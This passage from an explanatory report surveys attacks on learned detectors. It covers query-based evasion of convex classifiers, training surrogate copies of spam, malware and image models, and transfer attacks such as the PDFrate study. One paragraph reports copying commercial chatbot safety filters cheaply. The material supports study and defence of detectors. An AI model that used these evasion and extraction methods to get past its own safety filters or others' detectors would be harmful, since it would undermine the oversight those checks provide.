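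The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less ordinary spam. But a spammer who could query the filter needed only about a third as many words to evade it. A maker who picks a learned detector by its accuracy on ordinary mail may therefore pick the one that is easier to evade.

### Evasion without reconstruction

The convexity result of Nelson and colleagues, described earlier, also covers detectors with curved boundaries. Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker measures an input's distance from the ideal input by adding up the changes to each feature. The inputs at distance exactly *C* form a diamond around the ideal input, or its equivalent in more dimensions. With *D* features, the diamond has 2*D* corners, and each corner differs from the ideal input in only one feature.

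The attacker queries the corners of the diamond. If the detector blocks all of them, convexity guarantees that it also blocks everything inside, so no passing input costs less than *C*. If it passes one corner, the attacker has found an evasion of cost *C*. Either result narrows the range that contains the minimal cost, and the attacker can repeat the test with a new value of *C*.

With 1,000 features and 25 steps of narrowing, this takes at most 2 × 1,000 × 25 = 50,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a more economical version, which searches one direction for several steps before checking the others. If *L* is the number of steps and *W* the number of directions, it needs at most

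*L* + (2⌈√*L*⌉ + 1) × *W*

queries, where ⌈√*L*⌉ is the square root rounded up. For 25 steps and 2,000 directions this comes to 22,025. Against a linear classifier the attacker can rule out half of the directions in advance, which reduces the bound to 11,025. The attacker can't do enormously better against convex blocked regions in general. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, prove that every method needs at least *D* queries in the worst case, or 1,000 here.

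The same search also works against hand-written rules. For example, a bank's rule might block any account that makes more than 50 transfers in a day and sends more than £10,000 in total. This blocked region is convex, so an attacker can search it just as they would a learned detector's convex region. Fitting a rule to data gives no protection against this kind of attack. The attack's difficulty depends much more on the shape of the boundary and the number of features.

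An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can still be impossible in practice. If the passing region is the convex one, as in an anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour, the best method that Nelson and colleagues offer takes on the order of *D*⁵ queries, where *D* is the number of features. For 1,000 features that is 10¹⁵ queries, before constants and logarithmic factors, which would take more than two million years at a million queries a day.

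The number of queries needed also depends on how the attacker measures changes to the input. If the attacker wants to minimize straight-line distance instead of the sum of the changes, and the blocked region is convex, getting within a fixed factor of the minimum can take exponentially many queries. With 1,000 features and a factor of 2, the proven worst case is above 10⁶² queries. This result applies to finding a nearly optimal evasion, so an attacker who will accept a much more heavily altered input may quickly find one that passes. The result also assumes that the attacker starts with a passing input.

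### Where the results stop

All these procedures assume, generously, that the attacker knows the features and can produce any combination of them. Nelson and colleagues say it is generally difficult to work backwards from desired feature values to a real object. Several objects may have the same features, and some combinations of features may not match any real object. Hiding the features can therefore protect a detector even when hiding its training data does not. It protects a rule list in the same way, although the words on a blocklist are often easy to guess.

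Queries also cost money and attract attention. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million spam messages delivered, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Nelson and colleagues note that searching around the attacker's ideal message makes it easier for a defender to infer what the attacker wants to send. Attackers can spread these queries over many accounts or send them slowly, but this adds to the cost. An attacker who trains a surrogate on collected data, instead of choosing exact queries, may avoid some of this exposure.

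A deployed detector may also change during the attack. Lowd and Meek simulated one round of this with the Hotmail filters. Adding words from lists found by querying made the filters block 63% to 99.9% less spam. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on messages containing such words, giving these messages extra weight, and the filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as before the attack. The new training set included the attack itself, so retraining on ordinary new mail might not have had this effect. The simulated spammer also kept using the same list, whereas a real one could look for new words. The researchers assumed, and said they hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

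Random answers would disrupt the procedures too, but Lowd and Meek expected an attacker to overcome a fixed error rate by repeating queries.

The theorems do not cover deep neural networks, which can divide the input space into regions that are neither convex nor connected. A small region of inputs that pass the detector might lie very close to the attacker's ideal input without showing up in the detector's answers to nearby inputs. In 2010, Nelson and colleagues thought that efficient near-optimal evasion was probably impossible for disconnected regions in general, unless the attacker could exploit some known structure in the classifier. They listed support vector machines with curved boundaries as an open problem. These results don't show that a hidden neural network is easy to work out, but they don't show that it is safe either, because the same irregular boundary that makes the smallest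 evasive change hard to find may leave many slightly larger ones easy to find.

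## What an attacker needs to train a copy

An attacker who can't work out a neural network's rule from carefully chosen queries can train a second network, called a surrogate, to imitate the first. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which earlier answers help the attacker choose more informative queries. To copy a hidden mail filter, the attacker would gather real or made-up messages, record the filter's answers to them, and train the surrogate on the results. The attacker would then compare the surrogate with the filter on messages held back from training. If the two disagreed too often, the attacker would gather more messages and repeat these steps.

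The filter's maker trained it on a private set of messages and their labels, and an attacker training a surrogate has to find a substitute for both. The substitute messages need to be "in-distribution", meaning that they resemble the filter's own training examples. In place of the labels, the attacker needs a training signal, which is any source of the right answer for each message.

According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an attacker doesn't need the training data, only the ability to send inputs to the target and receive its predictions. The attacker can use those predictions as labels to train the copy. The original training inputs are harder to replace, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on how good the substitutes are.

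### Three training signals

The terse bank notice from the mail filter example shows how the possible training signals differ. People would label the notice legitimate, but the filter labels it "blocked" with a score of +1, which logistic regression would turn into a confidence of 0.73. A surrogate trained on the original labels would learn to deliver such notices, while one trained on the filter's labels would learn to block them. One trained on the filter's scores would also learn that the decision was fairly close.

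Scores contain more information than labels, so they should produce better copies. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and report that every paper comparing the two found scores better. But Shafran and colleagues found hardly any difference when the attacker had a good share of the target's own training images. Their target classified images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. Copies trained on scores, on the target's labels and on the original labels were about equally accurate. With 30% of the training images, the copies also learned at about the same speed.

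The quality of the inputs explains much of this disagreement. Shafran and colleagues also tested attackers who had few training images and added other pictures to them:

| Attacker's images | Copy's accuracy from labels | Copy's accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training images, plus random pixels | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% of the training images, plus photographs of house numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
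| 10% of the training images, plus random pixels | 81.31% | 82.56% |

Scores helped attackers a lot when most of their inputs were meaningless, but very little when they had 10% of the real inputs. Replacing scores with labels therefore mainly hinders attackers who lack good data.

Zhang and colleagues show how scores can make up for missing inputs. Their target sorted pictures of clothing into ten classes. They trained a copy without any pictures from eight of the classes, and it still recognised 68.7% of the test pictures in those eight. The copy could do this because the target gives every picture a score for every class. A picture of a shirt, for example, might get a small score for "coat", and the copy can learn something about coats from that score. When the researchers also removed every training picture that the target had scored above 10% for a missing class, the figure fell to 16.9%.

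A detector reveals less in each answer than a model with many classes because it has only two. A label from a ten-class model can carry up to log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, while a detector's label can carry at most one. A detector's score also gives the attacker a single number instead of ten to compare.

The target's answers are sometimes better training data than the original labels. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose makers had trained it on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had none of these pictures but had ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The researchers trained one model on the public labels for a tenth of ImageNet and another on the target's answers for the same number of pictures, using the same training technique. The model trained on public labels classified 62.5% of test pictures correctly, and the one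 trained on the target's answers classified 64.5% correctly. So the copy gained a little of the private pictures' benefit through the target's answers.

### How much the right inputs matter

Shafran and colleagues describe an attacker by three things: in-distribution data, other data, and a policy for choosing queries. Earlier studies had often varied all three at once, so when an attack did well, it was hard to tell whether the attacker had chosen queries cleverly or had started with good data.

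Shafran and colleagues explain the importance of in-distribution data with a model that sorts points on a graph by whether they lie above or below the line *y* = α*x*, where α is 1. Its users care only about points with *x* between 20 and 80, but the attacker doesn't know this and may query anywhere from 0 to 100. If the same line runs across the whole graph, the attacker has to find only α, and queries outside the useful region are as informative as queries inside it. The researchers say two data points are enough to find α.

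Now suppose that the boundary follows one new line below 20 and another above 80. Each new line has a slope and an intercept, so the attacker must find five numbers and needs at least six points. Splitting each outer region between two lines raises this to nine numbers and at least ten points. An attacker who sees only labels would need more queries, since a label shows only which side of the line a point is on. The useful part of the model is the same in all three cases, but copying it takes more work because the attacker can't tell which queries are relevant.

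The mail filter gives "prize" the same weight in a random string of words as in a real message, so an attacker can learn that weight by testing random strings. A neural network's output on random strings may reveal little about how it classifies real mail.

To measure the effect in real models, Shafran and colleagues gave the attacker a random share of the target's training examples and let the target return full scores. They used CIFAR-10 and MNLI, a language task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

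| Share of the training examples held by the attacker | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| (the target itself) | 95.54% | 83.64% |

Attackers could then add other inputs until the number of queries equalled the size of the original training set. On CIFAR-10, this improved the results of an attacker with 1% of the training data by up to 50%, but improved those of an attacker with half of the data by at most 1.4%.

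Other inputs help only if the target's answers to them also help predict its behaviour on relevant ones. To test this, the researchers altered the target to return a made-up answer whenever the original model had low confidence. The made-up answers were consistent across similar inputs, so an attacker couldn't dismiss them as noise. Copies trained with additional inputs became less accurate because they partly learned these answers, and some did worse than copies trained only on the attacker's few real examples.

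With text models, by contrast, sentences from Wikipedia and random strings of real words remained useful in some of the tests with the altered target, because they share many common words with the sentences in MNLI and the model was often confident about them. Random strings of letters helped much less. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues had earlier used random queries to copy text models in *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2019). An attacker with no private messages may therefore still get useful answers from a text detector by sending it ordinary words.

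The altered target is also a poor design for a working detector. Shafran and colleagues present it as a way to measure what attacks rely on, not as a defence, and its stricter settings made it much less accurate for honest users. In one version, raising the confidence threshold from 75% to 95% reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 60.4%. A spam filter built this way might also let new kinds of spam through, because it would give made-up answers to unfamiliar messages.

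Shafran and colleagues conclude that extraction works, and that an attacker needs fewer queries with in-distribution inputs but can make up for a shortage of them by sending more queries. If the target's answers to unrelated inputs are uninformative, the attacker can't succeed with both few queries and few in-distribution inputs. Someone with plenty of in-distribution data gets little from the target except labels, although the researchers expect the target to be the cheapest source of labels in some fields, such as medicine.

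Their attacker had some of the maker's actual training examples, so these experiments don't show whether different examples of the same kind would have worked as well. Shafran and colleagues think they might. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, provide some evidence, since they attacked a CIFAR-10 model of 95.5% accuracy using other people's pictures:

| Pictures sent to the target | Best accuracy of the copy |
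|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other things | 93.5% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% |

The first copy came within two percentage points of the target without using the target's training set. CIFAR-100 is an unusually good substitute because its makers drew it from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues also found that attacks using a different collection of similar pictures were highly effective. A private training set therefore offers little protection against copying if good substitutes are public, and may offer much more if nothing similar is available.

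### Copying without real examples

An attacker with no suitable data can query the detector with random inputs, but some networks are extremely hard to copy that way. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a small network can give a nonzero output on at most one in *p*^*k* of its possible inputs, where *p* is the number of values each feature can take and *k* depends on the size of the network. With pixels of 256 values and *k* = 3, an attacker could need about 17 million queries to find those inputs. This is a worst case, similar to the password-like detector in the previous section, and a network trained for a practical task may be much easier to copy.

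Jagielski and colleagues say that extracting a model by training a copy is hard without natural data, and they assume that their attacker can collect public, unlabelled examples. They expected generative models, which produce artificial images or text, to make this assumption unnecessary.

The share of random inputs that are useful to an attacker is hard to estimate because it depends on how the model's confidence is set. Shafran and colleagues counted a random image as in-distribution if the CIFAR-10 model was at least 90% confident about it. After they adjusted the model to make it less confident, only 0.00001% of random images qualified, or one in ten million. At the model's normal setting, 59% qualified. The smaller figure is better treated as an illustration than as an estimate of the attacker's odds.

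Truong and colleagues improved on random images by training a generator network to produce images that the copy and the target scored differently. At the same time, they trained the copy to match the target's scores on those images. As the copy improved, the generator had to produce new images on which the scores differed. The attacker needed no real images, but did need a very large number of queries.

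On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, while the target scored 95.5%. On house numbers, it reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, against the target's 96.2%. The second task is much easier to copy, since even random-noise queries produced a model with 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues note that their query counts exclude tuning the attack, and that the attack's accuracy may be sensitive to its settings.

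Other researchers have had trouble repeating such results. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, ran Truong and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, and their copy reached only 59.09%. Part of the difference may be that Nguyen and colleagues did not match the range of the target's inputs to the range of the generated images, because a real attacker would rarely know the target's input range. Truong and colleagues had earlier failed to reproduce a rival method's published accuracy, getting 45.6% at best.

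Nguyen and colleagues' own method uses labels rather than scores. With 10 million queries, it produced a copy with 85.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 95.55%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the copy reached 56.42% and the target 77.28%. By 2025, an attacker could train a copy for the easier of these tasks without scores or real images, but it was still clearly worse than the original.

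Nguyen and colleagues also point out that an attacker without in-distribution data can't tell how good the copy is. With earlier methods, the copy's accuracy rose and fell unpredictably during training. In one run of a competing method, it was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Nguyen and colleagues reduced these swings, so stopping at a bad moment does less harm to the copy, but the attacker still has no direct way to check the final result.

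Oliynyk and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures resembling those the target would normally receive. They sent the target at most 45,000 queries and received only labels in return. They report results comparable to those of earlier attacks that used no real data and about a hundred times as many queries. They also say theirs was the first effective attack of its kind to use fewer queries than the target had training examples.

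This attack is "data-free" only in a narrow sense. The attacker had no collection of real pictures but used Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on a huge number of them, including pictures of cats and ships. The attacker also had to know what the target was for to request the right pictures. The attack needed fewer queries largely because its inputs were better, which is consistent with Shafran and colleagues' argument, but such inputs are now much easier to produce.

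Public models can also give the attacker a better starting point for training. To copy a classifier that was 78.4% accurate, Zhang and colleagues sent it 10,000 in-distribution pictures. The copy reached 78.1% accuracy when it started from a network already trained on ImageNet, but 20.1% when it started from random weights. An attacker copying a text detector can easily download a general language model to start from, but may find no suitable model for copying a detector that reads a company's internal log format.

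### What a copy costs

Shafran and colleagues use CIFAR-10 to work out when theft would save money. They assume that anyone can collect the pictures free from the web, so only labelling costs money. At Amazon's price of $0.04 a label, the maker would pay 60,000 × $0.04 = $2,400. The thief breaks even at a price per query of

$2,400 / number of queries.

The price per query is $0.00012 for Truong and colleagues' 20 million synthetic images and $0.80 for an attacker who sends only 3,000 real examples, or 5% of the collection. The table applies the same calculation to the two newer attacks and also lists the cost at $0.0005 a query, Google's minimum price in 2016.

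| Inputs sent to the target | Queries | Break-even price per query | Cost at $0.0005 per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images, Truong and colleagues | 20,000,000 | $0.00012 | $10,000 |
| Synthetic images, Nguyen and colleagues | 10,000,000 | $0.00024 | $5,000 |
| Images from a public generator, Oliynyk and colleagues | 45,000 | $0.053 | $22.50 |
| Real examples, Shafran and colleagues | 3,000 | $0.80 | $1.50 |

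At that price, the two attacks with millions of queries would cost more than honest labelling. The attack with a public image generator would cost about 1% as much, not counting the cost of running the generator and training the copy. Shafran and colleagues claim that thieves bear costs comparable to the maker's. That therefore depends on how cheaply an attacker can get realistic inputs, and the claim looks weaker now that image generators are widely available.

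The models in these rows aren't equally good, however. Shafran and colleagues say that 3,000 examples are enough to extract a model, but on CIFAR-10 a copy trained on even 10% of the training data reached only 79.21% accuracy. They found 5% sufficient for two simpler tasks, recognising house numbers and deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The second task may be a better guide to text detectors, since it also involves sorting text into two classes.

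When a good unlabelled collection is available, labels are a small expense for both the attacker and the maker. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures without labels, and used a technique that learns from labelled and unlabelled pictures together. The copy reached 87.98% accuracy with 250 queries and 93.29% with 4,000, against 95.75% for the target. A maker could lower its own bill with the same technique, since 250 labels from Amazon would cost $10.

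Usage limits can matter more than prices. If a service allowed 100 queries per account per day, 20 million queries would take a single account almost 550 years, and 45,000 would take 450 days. Nguyen and colleagues believe that attackers could easily get around these limits with many accounts. Neither prices nor limits apply to a detector that runs on the attacker's own computer.

### Why even the original data may not give a faithful copy

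The figures so far measure accuracy. An evader needs fidelity, which even the original training data can't guarantee.

Training a neural network involves chance. The network starts from random weights and sees the examples in random order, and even small differences in how a graphics processor carries out the calculations can change the result. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier while holding some or all of these factors fixed, and measured how often the models agreed:

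| Test inputs | Starting weights and order both different | Starting weights and order both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Pictures altered to fool the target | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random pixels | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Researchers have concluded that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not, by training alone, make a copy that agrees with the target on more than about 93.4% of ordinary pictures. Agreement was much lower on altered pictures, which are closest to what an evader would send. Hiding the training data is therefore only one obstacle to training a faithful copy. However, an attacker may not need a perfect copy, since one altered input that gets past both models is enough.

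A copy can have high overall fidelity without reproducing the detector's errors. Suppose a mail filter misclassifies 50 of 1,000 messages. A copy that classifies all 1,000 correctly agrees with the filter on 950, so it has 95% fidelity, but it reproduces none of the filter's errors. A second copy also makes 50 mistakes, 30 of them on the same messages as the filter. It disagrees with the filter on the 20 messages that only the filter gets wrong and the 20 that only the copy gets wrong, so it has 96% fidelity. The second copy would be far more useful to a spammer, although its fidelity is only one percentage point higher.

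Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates reproduced the target's correct answers significantly better than its incorrect ones, so more accurate targets were easier to copy with high fidelity. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) raises the possibility that several surrogates agree with the target about equally well on a test set, yet differ from one another. A high fidelity score therefore does not establish that any one of them will behave like the target in use.

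### Detectors and their attackers

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that nobody was trying to evade. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, counts 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them on image classifiers. Detectors differ from these models in ways that should usually help an attacker, although the arguments that follow are mostly inferences, not measured results.

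Sceptics of secrecy point out that attackers already have harmful examples and can often find harmless ones easily, such as ordinary web pages for a prompt-injection detector. Researchers have assembled such a substitute dataset for PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files, as the next section describes. An attacker who can't find enough ordinary messages could ask a language model to write some, much as Oliynyk and colleagues used an image generator.

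A spammer already knows that the messages are spam and wants to know which of them a particular filter will pass. Human annotators can't supply that information, because it consists of the filter's mistakes. So Shafran and colleagues' point that a thief could buy labels elsewhere hardly applies here, even if the filter is only a labelling service.

An attacker can also profit from a copy that is no cheaper than the original. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a spammer plans to send ten million messages and earns $0.0001 from each one delivered. If a copy helps an additional 5% of them get through, the spammer earns another 500,000 × $0.0001 = $50. At $0.0005 per query, the copy pays for itself if it takes fewer than 100,000 queries, regardless of how much the maker spent on the filter.

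There is some direct evidence that attackers can copy detectors cheaply. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports using public attack datasets as a starting point to copy the safety filters of three commercial chat systems, with a rule-matching rate above 92%, for less than $85 in fees. The queries went to whole chat systems, so the copies may have learned some of the language models' own refusals as well as the behaviour of any separate filter. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), a paper on commercial antivirus products, cites research on copying malware detectors, *Stealing and evading malware classifiers and antivirus at low false positive conditions*. In another case, described later, researchers copied a mail filter using scores it had leaked.

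A detector should be hardest to copy when its harmless training examples are private and unusual, like bank transactions or a company's internal documents. Without a good sample of them, an attacker can't easily tell how the detector separates harmful from harmless. If the detector's maker can keep only part of the training set private, the harmless part is probably the better choice, since attackers wrote many of the harmful examples.

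## How much does knowing the training data help an attacker evade?

An attacker who lacks a detector's training data can often train a surrogate on similar data. To measure how much this weakens the attack, a researcher would run it twice against the same detector, changing only whether the surrogate was trained on the original data or on the substitute. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov came close to doing this in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, using PDFrate, an online service that scans PDF files for malware.

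### The PDFrate experiment

Visitors to PDFrate can submit any PDF and get a score from 0 to 100% for how malicious it looks. PDFrate uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which runs the file through a series of simple checks and then votes. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". The trees use 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. PDFrate's makers had publicly described 135 of these features but had not disclosed the other 67.

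The service offered three models with different training sets. Šrndić and Laskov attacked the one trained on 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files from Contagio, a collection that anyone could download. This let them simulate both an attacker who has the training data and one who doesn't.

For the attacker without the original data, the researchers assembled a substitute collection of the same size and composition. The malicious files came from uploads to the virus-scanning site VirusTotal during 18 days in March 2012, and the harmless files came from Google searches for PDFs. The researchers removed four files because they also appeared in Contagio.

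All the simulated attackers knew the 135 documented features and could alter 68 of them, though they could increase but not decrease 33 of those. Some attackers also knew that PDFrate used a random forest and could train their own with the same settings. The others did not know the algorithm and trained a support vector machine instead.

Each attack started from the same 100 malicious files. These came from Contagio, so PDFrate had been trained on them, which should make them harder to disguise than new malware. Before the attacks, PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. Šrndić and Laskov altered the files by adding content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignored, and used a separate analysis service to confirm that the files remained malicious.

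The researchers chose the alterations in two ways. In a mimicry attack, the attacker picks a harmless file and makes the malicious one resemble it in as many features as possible. The researchers did this with 30 harmless files for each malicious one, scored the 30 results on the surrogate, and sent PDFrate only the one with the lowest score. In a gradient attack, the attacker changes the file step by step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score, while keeping it similar to many harmless files. This works only if the score changes smoothly, so the researchers couldn't use it with a random forest surrogate.

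### A gain of five to nine points

All the attacks greatly lowered PDFrate's scores. The table gives the median score of the 100 files after each attack. For one combination, the paper's text gives only a range.

| What the attacker knows | After mimicry | After the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 42% | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% | not possible |
| Features and training data | between 28% and 42% | 29% |
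| Features, algorithm and training data | 28% | not possible |

Two comparisons isolate the effect of the training data. With a random forest and mimicry, replacing the substitute files with the original ones lowered the median from 37% to 28%. With a support vector machine and the gradient attack, it fell from 34% to 29%. These drops of nine and five points came after an attacker who knew only the features had already lowered the median by 58 to 66 points. The best attack without the original data left the median six points higher than the best attack overall.

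Whether a few points matter depends on the score at which a PDFrate user would block a file, which PDFrate's makers had not specified. At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would get through in every attack except mimicry with the features alone, and the original data would make little difference to an attacker using the gradient attack. At a threshold of 30%, at least half of the files would get through after the best attacks with the original data, and at most half after any attack without it. A strict threshold therefore makes the training data more useful to an attacker, but it also blocks more harmless files.

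### Knowing whether an attack will work

The substitute data produced a surprisingly bad model. A support vector machine trained on the original files classified 98.5% of the substitute files correctly, but one trained on the substitute files classified only 61% of the original files correctly, when guessing would have scored about 50%. The attacker would have had no warning, because the same model was 99.5% accurate on substitute files. The model also classified more than a quarter of the 100 attack files as harmless before the attacker had changed them.

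A model this bad could still guide a successful attack because the attacker mainly needs to know which changes make a file look more harmless. In one example, the gradient attack added pages, fonts, images and an author's name, all of which made the file look more like an ordinary document. A surrogate can be right about which changes help and still put the boundary between harmful and harmless in the wrong place. The attack also left room for error by moving the files far past the surrogate's boundary. The spammer in the earlier example also succeeded with an inaccurate surrogate, by continuing to change the message after it had fooled the surrogate.

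But an attacker with a bad surrogate can't tell when to stop. Šrndić and Laskov compared the scores that their own random forests gave the disguised files with the scores that PDFrate gave them:

| Data used to train the attacker's random forest | Median score on the attacker's forest | Median score on PDFrate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 18% | 37% |
| Original | 29% | 28% |

Suppose PDFrate blocked every file that scored above 30%. An attacker with the substitute data would see a typical disguised file score 18% on their own detector and send it with confidence, but PDFrate would block it. With the original data, the attacker would see a score of 29% and correctly expect the file to get through narrowly.

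The attacker probably made the first estimate worse by picking the file with the lowest of 30 scores, which favours files that the surrogate wrongly rates as harmless. The attacker with the original data picked files the same way, but that attacker's surrogate presumably made mistakes closer to PDFrate's, so its low scores were more reliable.

Having the training data therefore helped mainly by letting the attacker predict the result without sending anything to PDFrate. Šrndić and Laskov point out that defenders may detect test submissions, which makes an offline attack preferable. An attacker without the data can correct a bad estimate by querying the detector, which would have been easy with PDFrate because the service gave anyone an exact score.

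Šrndić and Laskov were surprised that the offline prediction was so accurate, because their forest used only 135 of the 202 features and chance plays a large part in growing a random forest. Voting among 1,000 trees may average out much of this randomness. An attacker with a neural network's training data might predict its behaviour less well, since Jagielski and colleagues found that two networks trained on identical data often disagreed about altered pictures (see the previous section).

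### What PDFrate cannot settle

PDFrate's other two models would have been a more direct test of secrecy, because their training data really were unavailable. One was probably trained on PDFs collected at a large university, and the other on files users submitted and rated. Šrndić and Laskov left both out because they couldn't simulate an attacker who had the data. Nobody knows whether files from Google and VirusTotal would have substituted for those collections better or worse than they did for Contagio.

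The attackers also knew the features unusually well. Šrndić and Laskov consider this the main reason the attacks succeeded and rank knowledge of the training data second. They didn't test an attacker who had to guess the features, saying they knew of no technique for such an attack. The experiment therefore can't show how much hiding the data would help if the features were hidden too. They advise makers of detectors with hand-picked features to hide a critical mass of information about those features.

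The attacker without the original data still benefited from it in one way. A support vector machine works better when its features are on a similar scale, so the researchers subtracted each feature's average and divided by its standard deviation. They calculated both figures from Contagio even when the attacker was supposed not to have it. A real attacker would have had to calculate them from the substitute files. The five-point difference between the gradient attacks may therefore understate the value of the original data.

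PDFrate was also a research system that its makers did not retrain regularly, and 100 files from one collection are a small sample. The gain could easily be larger or smaller for another detector.

### Why a surrogate's attack works on the target

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain mathematically why an attack on one model often works on another. They start with a small change to an input, for which a model's response is roughly linear. Let *g* be the target's gradient, which shows how quickly its error grows as each feature changes, and let *ĝ* be the surrogate's gradient. If the attacker moves the input a distance ε in the direction of *ĝ*, the target's error grows by approximately

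ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ,

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. When the surrogate is identical to the target, cos θ is 1 and the attack has its greatest possible effect. When the gradients are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the attack achieves nothing.

In the earlier example, the mail filter's weights for "prize", "transfer", "meeting" and "thanks" were 3, 2, −2 and −3, and the surrogate's were 2, 3, −5 and −2. Leaving out "pills",

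cos θ = (3×2 + 2×3 + 2×5 + 3×2) / (√26 × √42) ≈ 0.85.

If the spammer could add and remove words in fractional amounts, changes chosen using the surrogate would have 85% of the effect of equally large changes chosen using the real weights.

For a detector that is already in use, hiding the training data can affect only cos θ in this formula, because the target's gradient has the same length whoever attacks it. Demontis and colleagues found that a maker can shorten the gradient through stronger regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages complicated models. More strongly regularised models were harder to evade than otherwise similar ones, even when the attacker knew everything about them. This protection still works if the training data leak, though too much regularisation makes a detector less accurate on ordinary inputs.

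The surrogate's complexity also affects how well an attack transfers. A complex surrogate may learn quirks of its training sample, and an attack that exploits them may fail against a target trained on a different sample. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's error on a given input varied when they changed its training sample. The error varied less for simpler surrogates, and attacks developed against them generally transferred better.

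To test this, the researchers trained models to tell handwritten eights from nines. Each target had 5,900 training images and each surrogate had a different 5,900, and the attacker sent no queries. Attacks using the simpler surrogates worked about as well when those surrogates had only a fifth of their training images, or 1,180. An attacker may therefore need much less data than the maker used, if the data are similar.

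The main results also held for detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each app. Random forests were much harder to evade here than with the digits, because an attack that changes only a few features is unlikely to affect all the trees. PDFrate was also a random forest, but the attacks on it changed far more features. The gradient attack with the original data changed 45 features in almost every file.

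Demontis and colleagues did not give any attacker the target's own training data, so their experiments don't measure how much it would have helped. They also drew the target's and the surrogate's data from the same collection, whereas the substitute files in the PDFrate study came from different sources. Their results show how little data an attacker needs when the substitute is very good. The PDFrate study shows that a much worse substitute can also be enough, at least when the attacker knows the features and can change many of them.

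### When attackers know less

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, argue that researchers often make attackers look stronger than they are by giving them unrealistic knowledge. They describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- **Features:** which features the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning method.
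- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

They then tested an existing evasion attack on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, limiting one dimension at a time. In each setting, they tried 100 times to make the network mistake a digit for a particular wrong one. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded 80% of the time. Attackers with only part of the training set succeeded 18% to 19% of the time, although the attack worked on their own networks in at least 90% of attempts. One of these attackers had 70% of the original images. Others had 80% of them plus new images from the same source, but did hardly any better.

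These attackers were overconfident in the same way as the attacker who had PDFrate's substitute data, but with much worse consequences. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that withholding 30% of the training images would prevent more than three-quarters of otherwise successful attacks. Hiding all of a detector's training data would then look like a strong defence.

But the attacker with full knowledge also worked on the target network itself, while the others had to train their own. To isolate the effect of the data, Suciu and colleagues would also have needed an attacker who trained a new network on the complete original set. That attacker would probably have succeeded less than 80% of the time too, because networks trained on the same data differ by chance.

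*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this effect of retraining can be. The researchers attacked Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but Gmail uses its answer to choose a malware scanner, so a disguised PDF may go to a scanner meant for another file type. Google had published the exact model it was using, and with it the researchers could fool Magika about 90% of the time by changing ten bytes of a file. When they prepared the files on one retrained network and tried them on another, the success rate fell to 35%.

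Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who has data similar to Google's but not the same files. However, they say the networks in this test differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Much, and perhaps all, of the fall from 90% to 35% therefore came from retraining rather than from different data. Retraining may also explain a good part of the fall from 80% to 18% in the digits experiment.

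Attackers who don't have the training data can recover much of the effectiveness they lose. Nasr and colleagues trained several networks and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. As they added networks, the attack came close to working as well as one on the target itself. This takes more computing power but doesn't require the original data. Google adopted a stronger defence that the researchers had developed, rather than relying on retraining. Against that version, an attacker with extensive resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time.

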